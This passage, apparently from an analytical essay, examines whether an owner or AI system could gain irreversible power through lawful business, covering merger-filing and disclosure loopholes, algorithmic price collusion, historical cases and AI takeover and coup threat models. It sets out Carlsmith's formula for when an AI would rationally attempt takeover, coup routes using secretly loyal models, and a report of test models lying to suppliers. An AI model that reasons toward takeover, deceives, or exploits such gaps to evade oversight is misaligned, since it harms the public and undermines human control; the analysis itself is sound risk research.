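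Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding itself. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the lawsuit began.

Meta won the FTC's monopoly case because the judge found that it competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC still maintains that Meta kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. If the judge is right, competitors restrained Meta before the courts could. All three attempts to break up a large technology company have failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

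The Google search case took 4.9 years from lawsuit to remedies, during which Google's parent, Alphabet, more than doubled in value. Over the same period, a business with an edge of 0.1 would grow by a factor of 1.6 relative to everyone else, and one with an edge of 0.5 by a factor of about 11. At an edge of 2.3, the formula gives a factor of more than 70,000, but the business would have run out of customers or capacity long before the ruling. Courts can order a company to stop some conduct while a case continues, but they seldom do so in monopoly cases.

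### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before completing the deal. According to the law firm Akerman, the 2026 threshold is $133.9 million. For deals below $535.5 million, the requirement generally applies only if one party has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million.

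The parties must then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the investigation often lasts most of a year, and the officials have to go to court to block the deal. The 30-day wait matters little even to a very fast business, since an edge of 2.3 adds about 21 per cent in that time.

Buying through many small companies does not avoid the threshold. The FTC's rules define a "person" as an ultimate parent and everything it controls. In the rules' example, a human and the two otherwise separate corporations he controls count as one person. Control means holding at least half of a company's voting shares or having the contractual power to appoint at least half of its directors. If ten thousand firms with the same majority owner each buy part of one company, their purchases are therefore counted together.

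But purchases of *different* companies do not count together toward the filing threshold. An owner could buy a thousand unrelated businesses for $100 million each, spending $100 billion in total, without filing once. A congressional committee counted more than 260 acquisitions by Google between 2001 and 2020. A 2021 FTC study found that five large technology companies had made 616 deals worth over $1 million each in a decade without having to report them. Wix's $80 million purchase of Base44 was also below the threshold. The authorities may challenge a deal of any size, but they have to learn of it first. An owner who founds firms instead of buying them has no acquisitions to report.

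The definition of control also depends on legal rights, so it does not cover influence through advice. If 10,000 separate owners follow the same agent's recommendations, neither the agent nor the company that operates it controls their firms under the merger rules.

Some companies have tried to structure deals to avoid a premerger filing. Under FTC Rule 801.90, officials ignore any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* (Leckerman, Wyant and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which medical-device companies had split the payment for one purchase among several agreements. The companies paid $12 million, the largest penalty so far for failing to file.

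Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 is harder to classify. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and core engineers, while Groq remained an independent company. The companies apparently made no premerger filing, because the FTC does not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset and the filing law does not cover hiring. Two senators suggested that the deal was structured to avoid the filing requirement. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a deal with real economic substance is lawful even if the parties chose its form to avoid review. Leckerman and colleagues warn, however, that a legitimate business reason may not save a structure designed to avoid filing. Both readings come from law firms, and few cases have tested them.

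The penalties are small for a rich company. The maximum is $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 over a $6.1 billion sale made three years earlier. Officials can also make the more serious demand that the buyer sell what it bought, but separating two companies gets harder the longer they have worked as one.

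### Copies that set prices for rivals

Competitors who agree on prices break the Sherman Act even if none of them has a monopoly. The offence requires an agreement between separate parties. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, since they pursue one interest. Someone who owns 10,000 shops outright may therefore set the same prices in all of them, and only the law on monopolisation limits those prices.

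Copies of one model that work for different owners are a harder case. Two hotels in a small town might use the same model to set room rates. Each copy works out that a price cut would make the other hotel cut its prices too, so both keep them high. Guests pay more, but the hotels have only watched each other's prices, which is legal.

AI agents could well push prices above the competitive level in practice without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 did this in a simulated market. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all of them seemed to have adopted pricing software.

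Two US appeals courts reached different results in cases about the same hotel software. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels in August 2025, and the Third Circuit allowed one against Atlantic City casino hotels to proceed in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the two complaints alleged different facts. The Atlantic City plaintiffs said that each hotel supplied private, current data on prices and bookings, that the software used all the hotels' data to recommend rates, and that the hotels accepted about 90 per cent of the recommendations. They also alleged that managers could override a rate only in "extreme circumstances" and that the system scored managers on how often they overrode rates.

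The Third Circuit ruled only that these allegations, if true, could amount to an agreement, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them. In *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, Kully and Kadoura (2026) see a consensus forming among judges that pooling rivals' confidential data makes such a claim plausible. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that using the same tool as a rival is not by itself a problem.

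By that reasoning, the two hotels in the small town are probably safe if each copy sees only its own hotel's records. They would face much greater legal risk if the copies shared a memory, or if the supplier used one hotel's bookings to advise the other with both hotels' knowledge. Shared training can make the copies behave alike, but a plaintiff would find it hard to base a case on that alone.

Some states have gone further than federal law. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers software that uses competitors' data to influence prices and makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive its first stage. But the law still applies only if there is an agreement or somebody is pressured to adopt the recommended price. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes a proposed class action against companies including Walmart and BP. Economic Liberties,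 which campaigns against monopolies, reports in *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* that California petrol stations have already been sued under the new law.

New York restricted software that sets rents, and the software company RealPage challenged the law in late 2025. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of the law on constitutional grounds.

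An open agreement between companies attracts lawsuits much faster than matching advice from copies of one model. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google have sued the companies, alleging that their public agreement to slow AI development is illegal. If copies of one model at all four companies had independently recommended slowing down, the customers would have had no agreement to challenge.

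### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules work in days or weeks, but they mostly just inform people. These are the main US federal rules for an actor who buys shares or tries to influence politics.

| Activity | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying into a listed company | Holding more than 5% of its voting shares | 5 business days | Securities and Exchange Commission |
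| Lobbying | Being paid over $3,500 a quarter by a client, or spending over $16,000 a quarter on one's own lobbying | 45 days to register, then quarterly reports | Justice Department |
| Political or publicity work for a foreign principal | Any amount, with exemptions | 10 days | Justice Department |
| Independent spending on a federal election | $10,000 on one race, or $1,000 in the last 20 days | 48 hours, or 24 hours near the election | Federal Election Commission |

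A buyer that crosses the 5 per cent disclosure threshold can keep buying shares for five business days before it has to report its stake. Passive investors get longer. If 0.5 per cent of a company's shares change hands each day and the buyer accounts for a fifth of that trading, it gains another 0.5 per cent of the company in those five days. A faster program would not help much, because buying more aggressively drives up the price.

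Splitting a holding among many companies does not get around the disclosure rule either. The rule covers everyone who directly or indirectly decides how to vote or sell the shares, and adds together the holdings of people who act as a group. But some financial contracts have escaped it. The investment firm Archegos used contracts with several banks to bet on share prices without owning the shares. By March 2021 its bets were equivalent to more than half of the freely traded shares in the media company ViacomCBS, and the public learned of this only when Archegos collapsed.

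AI agents could make it easier to run a large lobbying campaign without registering under US lobbying law. The law defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for a client on lobbying. An organisation without such a person does not have to register. If agents did all the research and drafting, and ten executives each spent an hour a week talking to officials, a large campaign might not have to register. Nobody seems to have tested this reading in court. Congress could close the gap by counting spending instead of human hours.

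The rules on foreign principals apply regardless of how much money is involved, and a deliberate violation is punishable by up to five years in prison. But in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Campaign finance law combines disclosure with limits. In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and companies could not give to candidates at all. Both people and companies could give unlimited sums to super PACs, which are committees that campaign independently of candidates. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be a non-profit organisation that does not name its own donors. Enforcement is also weak. In May 2025, the Federal Election Commission lost the quorum it needs to act on violations.

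AI could make disclosure more effective because anyone with an agent can read every filing on the day it appears, although somebody still has to act on what the agent finds.

### Backlash without a statute

A town can refuse a company a building permit, and customers and employees can leave it, without proving that it broke a law. Backlash can also make officials use powers they already have. Ida Tarbell's magazine articles about Standard Oil ran from 1902 to 1904 and turned many readers against the company before the government sued.

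The American public was already wary of AI in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey published that September, half of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. But answering a survey takes little effort, and fewer people will vote or protest over AI than say they are concerned about it.

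Data centres have provoked costlier opposition. They are large and noisy, use a lot of electricity and usually need local approval. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that faced delay or rejection amid local opposition between late March and June 2025. In August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre linked to Amazon. In November two Democrats won seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were one issue.

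Such opposition can limit how many copies of a model run in a given region. A developer can respond by moving to another county, so opposition slows growth most when electricity is scarce everywhere.

Technology companies lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the US Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

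The AI industry also funded opposing political groups ahead of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, raised more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

The Democrats won the November midterms. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors feared the result would slow data centre construction. But the president's party usually does badly in midterms, so the overall result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI or how much the companies' spending achieved.

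Existing agencies had begun to act before the vote. The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 under its consumer protection powers. The agency confirmed in October that it had demanded documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Congress also began its inquiry into Delaware's plan for AI-run companies within about three months of the proposal.

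The White House moved at a similar speed. On 29 September six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed voluntary commitments on AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline comes three months after signing, whereas the Google search case took almost five years to go from lawsuit to remedies. In three months, a business with an edge of 0.5 grows only about 13 per cent relative to everyone else. However, the audits concern safety and do not limit a company's wealth or market share.

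### When backlash fails

People can only object to a problem they notice, and a data centre is easier to notice than 10,000 small firms in different towns. If each firm takes a few customers from local competitors, no town loses enough for its residents to start a campaign. The connection between the firms would be newsworthy, but the public may have no way to discover it, because the United States has no working national register of most companies' owners.

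A company's popularity can delay regulation even when everyone knows what the company is doing. In 2015 New York's mayor tried to limit the number of cars working for Uber. The company mobilised its customers through its app, and the city dropped the plan. The city adopted a cap in August 2018, by which time the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. The cap stopped most further growth but left the existing cars on the road. An agent-run business that offers cheap medical advice or legal help could have much more devoted customers than a taxi service.

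A rich actor can also spend part of its gains on political protection. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of the industry, who lost. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins that the industry had wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won his state easily, but other legislators could see that opposing the industry might put their own seats at risk.

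Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. The companies might need such an exemption to cooperate on safety, but it could also let the current leaders decide among themselves how fast anyone advances.

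## From large influence to control over others

Wealth and influence amount to extreme power only if nobody can take them away. An exemption from antitrust law would be valuable, but a company that won one would still have to pay taxes and obey the courts, and Congress could later withdraw the exemption.

### Three levels of power

A large share of resources lets its owner hire people, buy companies and outbid rivals, but doesn't protect the owner from a hostile government. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia. He financed opposition parties and had allies in parliament. The authorities arrested him that October, he spent ten years in prison, and most of Yukos ended up with a state-owned rival.

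Someone with decisive influence over a government can usually get officials to do what they want, even if most other people object. The Gupta brothers, who owned mining, media and computer businesses, came close to this in South Africa under President Jacob Zuma. A deputy finance minister said that one of the brothers had offered him the minister's job weeks before Zuma dismissed the man who held it. But in February 2018 Zuma's party forced him to resign, and the brothers lost their influence.

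Irreversible control would have to survive what ended the power of Khodorkovsky and the Guptas. Most dictators don't have such control either, because their soldiers and officials can stop obeying them.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses a distinction from political philosophy to explain why large influence need not lead to control over others. "Power to" is the ability to do things, and money is an example. "Power over" is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who grows rich by curing cancer gains power to do things, and so do her patients. Illegitimate power over people, by contrast, always disempowers somebody. The routes to money examined so far mostly yield power to do things, so the ordinary-plan claim also depends on showing how that power becomes power over everyone else.

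### A trading company that came to rule

The English East India Company went from large influence to control over others more completely than perhaps any other firm. A royal charter of 1600 gave its merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For most of the next 150 years it bought spices and cloth, made profits and lobbied, sometimes illegally, to keep its monopoly. In 1695 Parliament investigated it for bribery and sent Sir Thomas Cooke, who had run the Company, to the Tower of London.

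The Company also had legal powers that no ordinary firm has. From 1661 its charter allowed it to keep forts and soldiers and to make war on non-Christian rulers. In 1686 it started its first large war by attacking the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The war went badly, and the Company had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon before it could trade again.

The empire weakened after 1707, and provincial rulers became largely independent. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest provinces, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with help from the Royal Navy and then joined a plot against the ruler. The plotters included Bengal's leading bankers and one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. He won largely because Mir Jafar kept much of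 the ruler's army out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became the new ruler and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums, including £234,000 to Clive.

In 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. This growth compounded much as profits do, but it depended on force. By the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000.

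The Company never had comparable power over Britain. After a famine that killed a large part of Bengal's population, it ran short of money in 1772 and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise it. Later laws gave ministers more control, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories. The Company had many shareholders and supporters in Parliament, which helps explain why the move from supervision to takeover took 85 years.

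When Company rule ended in Bengal, the British government took over and ruled until 1947. So the same power can be reversible for one group and practically irreversible for another. An AI company that dominated a small country might still answer to courts in Washington, but that would be of little help to the people who lived there.

### The conquistador comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three sixteenth-century conquerors to argue that an actor can take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

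Kokotajlo thought that better weapons explained only part of this. The invaders also had more experience with this kind of conquest, and were good at judging whom to befriend and when they could break their word. He concluded that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, even if it started with very few resources.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger than a few hundred invaders. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its ability to organise a defence, and Afonso took ports rather than whole civilisations. Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated horses, steel and ships. He briefly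 limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

The comparison is better evidence about allies than about business. The Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, so they depended on local allies who had their own reasons to fight. An AI could likewise exploit existing conflicts. But these conquests were wars, and none of the conquerors kept his position for long. The Spanish Crown removed Cortés from the government of Mexico within a few years, rivals murdered Pizarro, and Portugal replaced Afonso.

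### From seeking power to holding it

Unlike the conquistadors, an AI may not want power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out how an AI's desire for power might lead to disaster by 2070. In this scenario, developers become able to build capable AI agents that plan and understand the value of power, and have strong incentives to build them. Safe agents prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Their power then grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost theirs, which is a catastrophe for the long-term future.

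Carlsmith put the chance of going from $1 trillion of damage to permanent disempowerment at 40 per cent, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, and raised this to more than 10 per cent in 2022. He stressed that seeking power is very different from getting and keeping it. People may detect the attempt, recall the product or pass new laws, possibly with help from other AI systems.

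Carlsmith thought an AI could rely heavily on peaceful methods, such as selling useful goods and services. He also did not assume that a single AI must win. He pointed out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it.

He later examined when an attempt at takeover would be rational for an AI. The AI must be able to plan and act consistently, and it must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. It also has to prefer the gamble to its best peaceful alternative. Let *S* be how much the AI values a successful takeover, *F* a failed one and *B* the peaceful alternative, with any reluctance to lie or do harm already subtracted from *S* and *F*. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

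*p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Suppose *S* is 100 and *F* is 0. An AI that can get 90 by running a lawful business should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it expects its developer to retrain it and so values the peaceful option at only 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. Carlsmith observed that classic arguments for AI risk assume that takeover would be easy and almost certain to succeed, in which case even a slight preference for power could be enough to make an AI attempt it.

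### How much theory can predict

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can predict an AI's desire for power without knowing its goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent choose from a wider range of possible futures. He proves that, for some versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the more powerful position. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions.

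One of his examples shows why. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. An agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one of the ten three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because the second option would leave a one in twelve chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second option, which gives that outcome a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants.

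This problem disappears if one of the options is absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can always choose its favourite. Tarsney therefore thinks predictions of power-seeking are most informative when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power. They are much less informative about a world like today's, where many actors compete and seeking power is risky. Ordinary plans start in such a world, so the theory is least informative about their early years, when other people could most easily stop them.

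Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore seek some power, and that many will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control if they succeed. He accepts that money would help him with many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Evidence that power would be useful to an AI is therefore not enough to show that it would sacrifice humanity to get it.

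Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that formal models often describe an AI as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why that would be wrong. These models also include little about the people who design the AI and choose its training.

To support his claim that language models are not so simple, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do over months of work, and all three models in Andon Labs' September test lied to their suppliers. Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's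 objections therefore weaken the prediction that AIs will seek catastrophic power, but they don't show that the danger is small.

### Whether trade would be enough for an AI

Barnett thinks an AI would often do better by obeying the law than by attempting a takeover. A takeover might fail, and each added ally could expose it. War also destroys wealth that both sides could share through trade. He notes that people with very different values already live side by side without constantly trying to seize power by force. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people or escape. In Carlsmith's terms, this would raise *B*. Salib and Goldstein favour property and contract rights for AIs for a similar reason.

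However, becoming rich also improves an AI's chances in a conflict. Suppose an AI wants as many resources as possible, lawfully owns a share of them, and would lose everything if a takeover failed. It gains from an attempt if its chance of success is greater than its share. With 1 per cent of all resources it needs better than a 1 per cent chance, and with half it needs better than an even chance. Growing richer therefore makes the AI safer only if its share grows faster than its chance of winning. An AI that wants only a modest amount would have little to gain from a takeover at any point.

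Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Bales thinks an AI would have the strongest reason to control people if it were powerful enough to overcome them but still needed their work or feared their resistance. A much more capable AI might have no reason to give people orders, yet it could still take land and energy they need. One of Barnett's critics gave a peaceful example in which AIs lawfully buy farmland for other uses until many people can't afford food.

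Barnett objects much less to such a peaceful transfer of wealth than to a violent takeover, and he thinks AIs might deserve their wealth as much as people do. This is partly a moral disagreement, so evidence about AI behaviour can't settle it. But lawful trade could still lead to a situation people can't reverse, whether or not that would be bad.

Bales distinguishes several things people might lose: control over their own actions, the means to build a good life, or their say in where civilisation is heading. Peaceful accumulation threatens the last most directly. He imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on extremely ambitious and capable AIs, and that the case for expecting such AIs is still speculative.

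### A human owner

A person who owns thousands of agent-run firms can get rich without breaking the law, but to rule they would still need help from people who could refuse. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence. AI systems that obey one leader could replace these people, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order.

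The report describes two other dangers. The head of an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to himself and have them pass this loyalty on to later models, including some that armies use. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. These scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts in these fields, making it much more capable than the merely competent copies in Karnofsky's argument.

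In one of its scenarios, a company grows by fairly ordinary means until the last step. Its AI invents new technology, and the company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots. The government then tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive needs force to escape the antitrust case, so he has the robots make small drones and uses them to overpower the army and the government. The attack need not defeat a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other units stayed out of the fight, as much of the Bengal army did at Plassey.

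An elected leader has a route to control that looks more lawful. With exclusive access to excellent advice and persuasive messages, the leader might win large majorities, prosecute opponents selectively and weaken the courts step by step. Each step needs legislators, judges or officials to cooperate, but AI could replace officials who would otherwise refuse or talk to the press. A rich private owner would have to win such a leader's favour, and the Guptas' experience suggests that this favour can end quickly.

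Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers should also train their models not to help with a coup. Such training is difficult because some preparations for a coup look like legal lobbying, and a pattern may be visible only across many conversations. Exclusive access to advanced AI would make a coup much easier, since rivals with equally good AI could detect and resist an attempt.

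### The AI systems themselves

An AI with its own aims can't legally own what it earns, but governments could change this by recognising companies that AIs run without human owners. AIs might then build lasting wealth through ordinary business, but only with institutions' consent. A-corps, which humans would still own, would not go that far. Without institutions' consent, an AI would have to rely on human stand-ins. It could also copy itself onto machines that nobody can find, which would usually be illegal.

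Carlsmith considers a compromise in which people share power with an AI because they can't remove it, or think they would lose too much by trying. He doubts this would last if the AI had long-term goals, because it would keep looking for ways to gain more power. An AI could reach this position after years of peaceful trade. But to make it permanent, the AI would need either people's continued consent or the ability to withstand attempts to shut it down.

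### Nobody in particular

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces more and more of that participation, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if every AI follows its owner's instructions.

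For example, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having jobs. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the government would have more reason to listen to them. Forethought compares this to countries that rely on oil revenue and become less accountable to their citizens.

Ordinary plans alone could cause this kind of disempowerment. Each firm that replaces staff with cheaper agents is acting lawfully, and so is each party that lets an AI write its policies. However, no single actor would have extreme power, so this outcome doesn't support the claim that one owner or AI could gain it through ordinary plans.

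While people still have votes and property, they could tax AI companies, share out the income and reserve some jobs for humans, such as commanding troops or judging cases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections would weaken together, because companies that dominate the economy can also influence politics and culture. A country that limited its use of AI might also fall behind others that did not. Waiting would make it harder to change course, because after a generation without human engineers, tax officials or officers, a parliament that voted to switch the systems off might find nobody able to do the systems' work.
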